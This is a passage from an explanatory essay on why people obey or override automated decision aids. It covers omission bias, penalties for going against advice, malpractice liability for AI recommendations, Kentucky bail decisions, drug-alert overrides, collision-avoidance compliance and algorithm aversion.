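If a pilot thinks there is only a 5% chance of a fire but shuts down the engine because the computer recommended it, he must fear something about ignoring the computer. How easily he complies also depends on what happens if he does nothing.

### When doing nothing means complying

In the cockpit case, the engine keeps running until the pilot turns it off. Suppose instead that the computer will shut it down in ten seconds unless the pilot presses a button to cancel the shutdown. The pilot now complies by doing nothing and has to act to override the computer, so omission bias favours compliance.

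The pilot in the earlier example gives double weight to any harm he causes by acting. If he has to shut the engine down himself, he does so only when the probability of a fire is above 0.33. If the engine will shut down automatically unless he intervenes, the harm he might cause by acting is the fire, so he doubles the weight of a fire from 4 to 8 and leaves the weight of a needless shutdown at 1. He then allows the shutdown whenever the probability of a fire is above 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11. At a probability of 0.25, he would therefore allow an automatic shutdown but would not shut the engine down himself.

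Cars that drive themselves under human supervision already work like the second cockpit. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge crashes in which such a car killed a pedestrian. In one version, the car was on a safe course until the human took over and swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the car was heading for the pedestrian and the human did nothing. In their second study, 382 people judged cars under shared control. On average, they rated the human's blame and causal responsibility at about 83 for the wrong override and 70 for the failure to override. Drivers who had made no mistake scored between 22 and 24.

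A supervisor who expects to be judged this way has a reason to leave the car alone. But the two crashes also differ in who caused them, since only the human was at fault in the first, while the car was also at fault in the second. The gap was even larger when the human drove and the car supervised. The car scored 78 for wrongly taking over and 49 for failing to take over. People therefore judge a supervisor less harshly for failing to intervene than for intervening wrongly, whether the driver is a machine or a human.

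The supervisor can't expect the car to take most of the blame. When both had made a mistake, people blamed the human more than the car. When the human was supervising, the blame ratings were 70 for the human and 60 for the car.

Omission bias is best established in judgements of other people. In Gärtner and Sandberg's money experiments, letting people accept a suggestion by doing nothing had no detectable effect on their choices. In most of the experiments on wrong advice, people had to carry out the advice by hand. Skitka's students had to press a button, and the pilots who received a false fire alert had to shut down the engine. Omission bias should have made them comply less, so something else must have outweighed it.

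### A penalty for being wrong against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, suggest that people especially dread mistakes they make after rejecting advice that would have prevented them. They call the recommendation a default, but in their model nothing happens until the person decides. The recommendation instead serves as a reference point against which the person, or someone else, will judge the result.

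In the model, an aid and a person each have some evidence that the other lacks. The aid recommends either a safe option or a risky one, and the person decides. For example, a judge can choose the safe option of jailing a defendant or the risky option of releasing someone who might commit a crime. The judge and the aid's designer agree on how bad each mistake is, but the judge feels an extra loss after making a mistake by going against the recommendation.

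In the cockpit, shutting down the engine is the safe option. Let a be the cost of acting needlessly and m the cost of a miss, as before. Let d be the extra loss from a miss after a warning, and e the extra loss from acting needlessly after an all-clear. The pilot then faces these losses:

| | After a warning | After an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| Acts, but there is no problem | a | a + e |
| Does not act, but there is a problem | m + d | m |
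| Makes the right choice | 0 | 0 |

A fire warning raises the probability of a fire, p, and also lowers the probability at which a pilot should expect a smaller loss from acting than from not acting. After a warning, that threshold is a/(a + m + d), where a is the loss from acting when there is no fire, m is the loss from not acting when there is one, and d is the added loss from having ignored a correct warning. With a = 1, m = 4 and d = 3, the threshold is 0.125, compared with 0.2 if d were zero. After an all-clear, the threshold is (a + e)/(a + e + m), where e is the added loss from having acted against a correct all-clear.

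One reason people might feel such a loss, according to McLaughlin and Spiess, is that institutions look harder at mistakes made against advice. A doctor accused of malpractice has to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the candidate's test results were good.

The other reason is loss aversion. Suppose people compare each result with what they would have got by following the recommendation, and a loss weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, the ratio Tversky and Kahneman estimated. A pilot who ignores a real warning then feels a loss of 2.25 × 4 = 9 instead of 4, so d is 5, and the threshold after a warning is 0.10. By the same reasoning, e is 1.25, and the threshold after an all-clear is 0.36. Loss aversion would therefore make people too quick to obey a warning and too slow to go against an all-clear.

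Skitka's students did not show the first of these tendencies. In the nuclear scenario, they followed the computer's all-clear in only 31% of their choices. But they had nothing at stake, and McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish needless precautions less than failures to take necessary ones. An insurer may complain about an unnecessary test, but nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. If e is close to zero for this reason, the model predicts that people will follow warnings too often, but not all-clears.

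### How advice can be worse than none

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the extra loss from wrongly overriding a recommendation is larger, people follow the recommendation at least as often, and their decisions get worse or stay the same. As this extra loss grows without limit, people override only when they are practically certain, and mistaken overrides disappear. They also prove that in some situations a person would decide better with no recommendation.

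An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that in 1,000 flights with smoke in the cockpit, 200 engines are on fire, and the gauges are right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a fire. A pilot who follows the gauges shuts down 160 healthy engines and leaves 40 burning ones running. If each healthy engine shut down counts as a loss of 1 and each burning engine left running as a loss of 4, his total loss is 160 × 1 + 40 × 4 = 320.

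The pilot then gets an aid that warns in 60% of fires and in 30% of cases without a fire, independently of the gauges. When the aid warns but the gauges read normal, the probability of a fire is 11%. A pilot with a threshold of 0.2 ignores the warning, and his loss stays at 320. A loss-averse pilot with a threshold of 0.1 shuts the engine down. He catches 24 of the 40 fires he would have missed, but he also shuts down 192 more healthy engines. Excluding the extra loss that only he feels, his total loss is 352 × 1 + 16 × 4 = 416, which is 30% more than without the aid.

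The model does not easily explain why people follow an aid they are certain is wrong. The extra loss follows only from a mistake, and a student in Skitka's simulator who had read a perfectly accurate gauge could not make a mistake by ignoring the aid. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore also consider a fixed penalty, k, for any disagreement with the aid, even a correct one. The threshold after a warning is then (a − k)/(a + m), which reaches zero when k equals a. When k is at least that large, the model predicts that people will obey even warnings they know to be false. Having to type a reason for overriding an alert, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did, adds to k, and so does the effort of correcting an AI's suggestion.

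### Withholding uncertain recommendations

If people are too reluctant to override one kind of recommendation, the designer can make the aid give it less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this is the best response when the extra loss is small and the evidence meets mild technical conditions. For example, an aid should recommend jail less often to a judge who dreads releasing someone against its advice than to a judge who doesn't.

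The designer can also add a third output, "don't know", for uncertain cases. The person then learns that the risk is in the middle range, which two outputs can't show, and has no recommendation to go against. With this option, the designer can always find a rule that does at least as well as the person alone or the aid alone, whichever is better. In the example above, saying "don't know" every time would bring the loss back down to 320. If the aid could distinguish its stronger warnings from its weaker ones, giving only the stronger ones might reduce the loss further.

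Some aids give a risk score instead of a recommendation, but a doctor may still read a high score as advice to order a test. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest hiding mid-range scores. Hiding a score removes information, so it could harm but not help someone who felt no extra loss from going against advice. For someone who does feel that loss, the benefit of deciding freely in borderline cases can outweigh the harm.

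McLaughlin and Spiess did not test this theory on people. It requires the designer to know roughly how large the extra loss is, and users to treat the absence of a recommendation as neutral. A doctor who has learned that the aid usually flags dangerous cases may assume that an unflagged case is safe. The designer and the user must also agree on how bad each mistake is. If a judge cares too little about needless detention, for instance, a reluctance to reject advice to release people could bring the judge's decisions closer to what the designer wants.

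### Omission bias and the penalty together

McLaughlin and Spiess do not include omission bias, but their model is easy to extend. Let w be the extra weight a person gives to harm caused by acting. The threshold after a warning becomes

(a + w)/(a + w + m + d).

This threshold is lower than the neutral threshold a/(a + m) when d/m is greater than w/a, meaning that the penalty makes a miss worse by a larger proportion than omission bias makes needless action worse. The table shows the thresholds for a = 1, m = 4, w = 0.5 and d = 3.

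| Pilot | Calculation | Threshold after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1/5 | 0.20 |
| Omission bias only | 1.5/5.5 | 0.27 |
| Penalty only | 1/8 | 0.125 |
| Omission bias and penalty | 1.5/8.5 | 0.18 |

The penalty outweighs omission bias here because it adds 75% to the loss from a miss, while omission bias adds only 50% to the loss from a needless shutdown.

When the pilot in the last row relies on his own reading of the instruments, he has no warning to go against, so his threshold is 0.27. That is above the neutral 0.20, which means he is too reluctant to act. When the computer gives a warning, his threshold falls to 0.18, and that fall is commission bias. A researcher who measured only the 0.18 might conclude that he had neither bias, because it is close to neutral. To find both, the researcher would have to measure his threshold with and without a recommendation.

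The threshold could also fall without any penalty, if following advice protects people from blame. Suppose the computer's warning halves the weight the pilot gives to a needless shutdown, from 1.5 to 0.75, because he can say he did as he was told. With d = 0, his threshold is 0.75/4.75, or 0.16. His choices would look much the same as if he feared a penalty for ignoring the warning. Telling the two explanations apart requires a comparison with people who made the same mistake without advice.

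### Doctors who reject an AI's advice

Mock-juror experiments test whether other people judge a mistake more harshly when it went against advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Participants read about a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

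Doctors who accepted advice to give the standard dose received the best ratings, and doctors who rejected it received the worst. But doctors who rejected that advice also gave an unusual dose, so comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of going against the AI. The table makes this comparison for Tobia and colleagues' participants and for the three groups in a later replication, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

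| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In a 2020 experiment, going against the AI lowered the doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the nonstandard high dose lowered it by 0.68 points. Participants cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI than about whether the treatment was standard. Both of the doctor's options were active treatments, so omission bias can't explain the result.

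The penalty was much smaller in the replication. Among Americans it was 0.42 points at either dose, about a third of its earlier size. German physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Among these physicians, the penalty was 0.76 points for the high dose and a statistically non-significant 0.24 for the standard dose. Among other German adults, it was 0.30 for the standard dose and close to zero for the high dose. The smaller penalty may reflect a change in attitudes to AI between 2020 and 2023, but the samples also differ. Tacconelli and colleagues excluded nearly half of their American participants, compared with about a third in the original study.

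When the AI recommended the high dose, accepting and rejecting the advice had about equal results in all three groups of the replication. A doctor who rejected it lost about as much by going against the AI as he gained by giving the standard dose. The law may therefore encourage doctors to accept conventional advice, but it gives them little reason to either accept or reject unconventional advice.

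In every version where the doctor rejected the advice, the advice had been right. Participants may have blamed the doctor for overlooking useful information rather than for disobeying. The experiment also had no version without an AI, so the ratings can't separate a penalty for rejecting advice from protection for accepting it. Chugunova and Sele describe another experiment that included this comparison. Observers gave doctors who had used an automated aid less credit for correct decisions, but also judged their wrong decisions less harshly, which suggests at least some protection.

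### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed. Jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable when an AI had also found nothing than when the AI had detected the bleed, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

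This difference isn't necessarily unfair. If an AI found the bleed, it was visible on the scan, which is evidence that a careful radiologist should have seen it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the AI makes mistakes, and jurors took this into account. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, jurors sided with the patient about half the time, but a third of the time if they were told what proportion of the AI's all-clears were wrong.

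*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with 282 participants, varied how the radiologist had worked. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. The radiologist disagreed with the AI and missed the bleed in both versions, so part of the blame was for apparent carelessness. A radiologist can avoid that part without accepting the AI's finding.

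The radiologist in these cases had always missed something. The results show that ignoring a correct warning brings blame, but they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who obeyed a false one and operated on a healthy patient. If that mistake brought just as much blame, fear of blame would give doctors no reason to favour compliance.

Doctors seem to fear both ignoring a recommendation and acting on it. Some of those interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, for instance when it flags a patient as suicidal and the psychiatrist disagrees. But one also expected psychiatrists to be blamed if they trusted the machine and the patient died. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that a clinician may be liable either for following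 a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. It also reports that the body that handles negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. Until courts have decided more such cases, doctors have to guess which mistake would have worse consequences for them.

### Human advice and felt responsibility

A penalty for rejecting advice can arise even when no machine is involved. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) tested this with real money. Some people received written advice from an AI or a human to behave selfishly or generously, and others received none. All of them then chose how to behave, and separate evaluators could spend some of their own money to punish them.

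Evaluators punished selfish people more if they had ignored advice to be generous than if they had received no advice, and less if they had followed advice to be selfish. Both effects were about the same for AI and human advice. Evaluators held selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a human's, but did not punish them more.

If the same is true of mistakes as of selfishness, a pilot who dreads ignoring the computer would dread ignoring a knowledgeable colleague just as much. But the two differ, because people who ignore advice to be generous show that they knew better, whereas a pilot who overrides a warning may have been trying to do the right thing.

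People who expect less blame after following a machine may also feel less responsible. In Skitka's simulator, students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility obeyed more of its wrong directives. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. An AI system left them six, four, two or only one of six possible actions. People with only one option felt less responsible when the drone crashed, but they did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible than the other groups did. People who only receive advice keep all their options, so this experiment gives little reason to think that they would feel less responsible.

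### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines whether a recommendation changes the decisions of professionals with something to lose, which studies using mock jurors and simulated drones can't show. It covers about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013. Judges there decide over the phone, in a few minutes, whether a person under arrest must post money to leave jail. They could already hear whether an algorithm rated the person's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money when the risk was low or moderate, while the algorithm stayed the same.

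If recommendations only inform people, a recommendation to release should not have affected judges who already knew the risk level. But if judges fear blame for releasing someone who then commits a crime, the recommendation protects them from some of that blame, and they should become more lenient. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk cases in which judges did not require money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to high-risk cases, which had no recommendation.

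Some of that rise could have another cause, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Albright therefore looked at cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. The algorithm labelled a score of 13 moderate and a score of 14 high, and judges heard only the label. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the line than just above it, compared with 6.5 points before. The difference of about 6 points is an estimate of the recommendation's effect. Albright calculated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law, and adjusting for the rest gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Judges were lenient in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

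She also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges should be able to tell without an algorithm that these people are low-risk, yet lenient decisions still rose by 14 or 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information about risk, but weaker evidence of why. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges may have followed it because they felt bound to respect the law. They also had to give a reason for overriding it, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Albright's evidence for fear of blame is mostly anecdotal. For example, after a man released on low bail killed someone, a district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with a risk assessment.

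The idea that following advice protects judges explains the Kentucky results better than the idea that ignoring it gets them penalized, because the recommendation encouraged the choice that could get a judge into trouble. The results also don't show that the effect is specific to machines. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines, a much simpler tool, in which arithmetic mistakes that made recommendations too high or too low still affected the sentences.

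The judges were also willing to disagree with the recommendations. In cases where the law recommended against requiring money, the share in which they followed that recommendation rose 15 points from 31%, so they still required money in more than half. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that risk assessment reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were incarcerated, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations. This is consistent with Albright's findings, because she measured whether judges required money, and some defendants can pay to be released.

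Reluctance to override a decision aid can improve decisions as well as harm them. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, it does harm because it stops people from using information the aid lacks. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so most of them would have made better decisions if they had been more reluctant to do so.

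## When do people ignore the machine instead?

The Kentucky judges overrode most of their recommendations, and doctors reject an even larger share of the warnings from their prescribing software. Any explanation of why people obey automated aids must also account for these refusals. Many of them are reasonable, because most of a good alarm's warnings can be false.

### When most alarms are false

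A warning and a silence carry different information, and Meyer argued that people should respond to each separately. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler state the argument in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, compliance should depend only on how likely a problem is when the aid gives a warning. Reliance should depend only on how likely it is that there is no problem when the aid is silent. False alarms mainly reduce the first probability, and misses mainly reduce the second.

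Suppose that problems occur in 1% of cases, and that an alarm catches 95% of them but also goes off in 5% of the cases without a problem. In 10,000 cases, the alarm goes off for 95 of the 100 problems and for 495 of the 9,900 cases without one. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real. The table shows what happens when a designer improves either the detection rate or the false alarm rate.

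| Problems caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real | Problems among silent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 16% | 5 in 9,410 |
| 99% | 5% | 17% | 1 in 9,406 |
| 95% | 1% | 49% | 5 in 9,806 |

If an aid catches more problems, its silence becomes about five times safer to rely on, but the value of its alarms hardly changes. Cutting false alarms triples the value of an alarm, with little effect on how safe it is to rely on silence. A sensible user of the first decision aid would therefore trust its silence almost completely and doubt its alarms.

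Someone who hears the first alarm and knows nothing else should respond only if the 16% chance of a real problem is above their action threshold, which requires a miss to be more than 495/95, or about 5.2, times as bad as a needless response. If a needless response does one unit of harm and a miss does three, ignoring all 590 alarms does 95 × 3 = 285 units of harm, while responding to all of them does 495. Ignoring them is then the better policy, although it lets 95 real problems through. If a miss does 20 units of harm, ignoring the alarms does 1,900 and is a serious mistake. We therefore can't call ignoring the alarms a bias without knowing how bad a miss is compared with a needless response.

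Undue reluctance to act shows up when a miss is somewhat more than 5.2 times as bad as a needless response. A person with omission bias who gives double weight to harm caused by acting will respond only if a miss is more than 10.4 times as bad. If it is eight times as bad, that person ignores alarms that deserve a response.

### How people react to each kind of mistake

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two responses are independent. They asked 32 students to track a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge left its permitted range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third had an aid that caught all 40 of these failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A fourth had an aid that gave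 no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

| Aid | Agreed with true alarms | Agreed with false alarms | Agreed with silence when all was well | Agreed with silence during a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 96% | – | 93% | – |
| Gave false alarms | 93% | 35% | 92% | – |
| Missed failures | 100% | – | 82% | 5% |

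The misses had the effect Meyer's argument predicts. Students whose aid missed failures watched the gauge themselves and less often took the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing had failed, but when the aid did give an alarm, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first.

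False alarms seemed to have reduced reliance as well as compliance. The aid with false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent and concentrated on the joystick. Yet their tracking error before any alarm or failure averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or no aid.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that frequent alarms may be distracting, or that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people dismiss the whole aid. Alternatively, students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This would have made sense, because the aid gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials and only 56% of those alarms were real. It also fits the students' decisions, since they accepted the aid's silence about as often as students with the perfect aid did. It fits their slow responses less well,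 because preparation should have made them faster.

Frequent false alarms reduced commission errors but didn't eliminate them. Students still obeyed about a third of the false alarms, even though they knew the aid would often be wrong. Someone who didn't look at the gauge, and who thought obeying a false alarm was as bad as ignoring a real one, would have been right to obey, because slightly more than half of the alarms were real.

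Wiczorek and colleagues asked whether the same one-sided pattern appears when an aid makes both kinds of mistake. Sixty students judged whether a blurred grid of digits contained a 3, which stood for a threat. A red cue before a grid meant "threat" and a green cue meant "no threat". In one comparison, red cues were right 90% of the time, and green cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. In the other, green cues were right 90% of the time, and red cues were right either 75% or 95% of the time. The students also judged some grids without a cue, so the researchers could measure how far each colour shifted the students' willingness to report a threat.

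The quality of the red cues affected how students responded to green ones, but the quality of the green cues had no detectable effect on how they responded to red ones. When red was right only 75% of the time, students made no measurable use of green cues, even though these were right 90% of the time. Students learned after every grid whether they had been right, so misses were as easy to notice as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than causing a false alarm, so that any doubt about the aid makes them unwilling to relax.

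In all four groups, the students would have distinguished threats from harmless grids better by following the cues and ignoring the pictures. Threats appeared in half of the grids, and both mistakes lost the same number of points, so the students had no reason to favour one mistake over the other.

### Drug safety alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions, allergic reactions and excessive doses. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled the results of studies on interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

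An override rate of 80% is not necessarily too high. In the earlier example of an alarm that is right 16% of the time, a doctor who could perfectly tell real alarms from false ones would override 84% of all alarms. Researchers therefore also ask whether each override was justified, usually by having a pharmacist or doctor compare it with guidelines and the patient's records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that the share of justified overrides varied widely between kinds of alert and between studies of the same kind.

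| Reason for the alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |
| Kidney function | 74% to 97% | 12% to 88% |

The 12% comes from the review's table of individual studies, although its text gives 27% as the lowest figure for kidney alerts. Two of the studies looked at drug interaction alerts in intensive care in 2016 and 2017. In one, doctors overrode 92% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode about 87%, and reviewers judged none appropriate. Both the alerts and the reviewers' standards may have differed between the studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread in newer research, with inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%.

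A high share of appropriate overrides also does not prove that doctors considered the alerts. A doctor who dismissed all 590 alarms in the example without reading them would be right about 84% of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alerts can turn overriding into a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that could prevent harm. Five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

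Omission bias cannot explain why doctors reject so many alerts, because it favours withholding the drug, as it did in the prescribing experiment. The urge to treat, which Croskerry called commission bias, may explain this better, and so may the doctor's own knowledge of the patient. Two of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

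More specific alerts can have higher acceptance rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a previous record of such a drug, but only 4% of the rest. Genetic alerts don't take into account a patient's earlier experience, which is relevant evidence. But continuing a familiar drug also preserves the status quo, and it is unclear from these figures whether clinicians were responding to good evidence or were attached to the existing treatment.

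### Collision-avoidance instructions

Pilots have less freedom to disagree. When two aircraft come too close, an onboard collision-avoidance system tells the crew how to change their vertical speed, for example by climbing. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must obey immediately, even if the instruction contradicts air traffic control.

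Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used radar recordings from core European airspace to see whether pilots follow instructions from the collision-avoidance system TCAS. In *What's Going On Up There?*, which covers nine million flight hours, they classified only 38% of the instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots ignored the instruction or flew in the opposite direction. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

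These figures overstate deliberate disobedience. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the instruction, so some apparent refusals were late responses, although even then pilots flew almost a third of the instructions incorrectly. The figures also depend on how responses are scored. IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes a strict method that compares an aircraft's vertical speed with published limits, and a more lenient one that gives credit to pilots who have a large change to make and have not yet completed it. Pilots who flew the opposite way were not reluctant to act, and some may have been completing a manoeuvre they had already begun or following a controller.

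Pilots report fewer refusals than the radar data show. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of instructions, most often because they could see the other aircraft. Part of the gap may exist because pilots who responded late or weakly remembered themselves as complying.

Seeing the other aircraft is real evidence, and American rules allow pilots to decline an instruction when they are certain that they can keep a safe distance. But the evidence has to be very strong, because if a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb, ignoring the instruction is right only when the probability of a collision is below about one in 10,000. A pilot who might be looking at the wrong aircraft can rarely be that sure. It would be reckless to ignore a collision warning as readily as one could sensibly ignore a warning about a minor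 drug interaction, even if both were equally likely to be false.

### Distrust of algorithms

False alarms and extra evidence are reasons to doubt a particular aid. Some people may also dislike taking advice from algorithms in general. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015 for people's loss of confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Their participants became less willing to let an algorithm forecast for them, even after seeing that it was more accurate than they were. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) describes later work by Prahl and Van Swol in which bad advice reduced an algorithm's influence more than a human expert's.

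Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it "algorithm appreciation". Their participants gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person, although people with experience in the field relied less on the algorithm's advice.

The two findings contradict each other less than their names suggest. Chugunova and Sele propose that people welcome an algorithm's support but resist handing over the decision. Filiz, Judek and colleagues studied whether people would hand over a decision in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. They told 143 students that an algorithm would complete a task successfully 70% of the time and a human expert 60% of the time, and paid them €4 for a success. Choosing the expert cost a student €0.40 on average, but 39% did so. The share was 49% when the task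 was driving, reading medical scans or assessing criminal cases, and 29% when it was matchmaking, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather.

The serious tasks also raised moral questions that the trivial ones did not, so the stakes may not explain the whole difference. The students had to hand the entire task to either the algorithm or the expert. A person using an automated decision aid keeps the final decision, so this experiment provides little evidence about how often someone would override a warning.

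Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested how people respond to algorithmic advice in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance, made by either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They found no sign of automation bias, and neither did a second experiment that also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants in the second experiment were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between algorithmic and human predictions.

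In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers were similarly selective, trusting and following the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect.

Following advice that agrees with one's own view can be rational, because two independent sources that agree are more likely to be right, but a teacher's ethnicity is not that kind of evidence. In both studies, people who rejected a recommendation may have done so because it conflicted with an opinion they already had, rather than because it came from a machine.

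### Sticking with one's own answer

Gill and colleagues used rock-paper-scissors to study how such refusals develop over time. A player who picks at random can't be beaten in the long run, but most people fall into patterns that an algorithm can exploit. In each of 50 rounds against human opponents who had no algorithm to help them, 88 participants chose a move, saw an algorithm's recommendation, then kept their move or switched. Consistently following the advice raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and lowered the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%.

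Participants rejected the algorithm's recommendation 50.2% of the time when it differed from their own choice. The half with the lowest rejection rates beat their opponents, while the other half did worse than theirs. As a group, participants gained almost nothing from the algorithm.

The table shows how often they rejected advice in the next round, depending on what they had just done and how it had turned out.

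| Result of the round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 21.1% | 55.2% |
| Draw | 28.1% | 56.3% |
| Loss | 33.4% | 38.9% |

Participants who had followed the advice became more likely to reject it as their results got worse. Those who had rejected it were as likely to reject it again after a draw as after a win, but less likely after a loss. The columns differ partly because people who generally dislike the advice appear more often in the right-hand one. Gill and colleagues allowed for this by comparing each participant's choices with that person's other choices. Having rejected the advice still raised the odds of rejecting it in the next round by about 74% after a draw, but lowered them by about 29% after a loss.

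Gill and colleagues conclude that participants judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves. The procedure may also have contributed to the rejections, because participants had already chosen a move and could reject the advice by keeping it. Omission bias and attachment to the status quo would both have favoured rejection. The benefit of the advice was also hard to see, because even good advice lost nearly a third of the time and a participant could easily receive several losing recommendations in a row. Participants who had seen more losing recommendations in the first 20 rounds rejected more advice later.

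Caro and de Tejada Cuenca studied retail managers who rejected a system's advice on marking down stock. Gill and colleagues cite other field research in which store managers kept their initial attitude to an algorithm even after it had produced good results.

### What favours ignoring and what favours obeying

The medical students in the prescribing experiment followed 64% of the false alerts, whereas clinicians in hospitals override most drug interaction alerts. The students had just heard that the alerts were highly accurate, but clinicians have seen many unnecessary ones and often know how a patient reacted to the drug last time. Most of the evidence shows the same contrast.

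| Condition | Favours ignoring the aid | Favours obeying it |
|---|---|---|
| Past warnings | Many were visibly false | Nearly all were right |
| Other evidence | The person already has it, such as a patient's history | Getting it takes time or attention |
| The person's own view | Formed before the advice, and different from it | Absent, or in agreement with it |
| Effort | Obeying means changing a choice already made | Overriding means giving a reason |
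| Stakes | A needless response is costly | A miss would be disastrous, or would bring blame |

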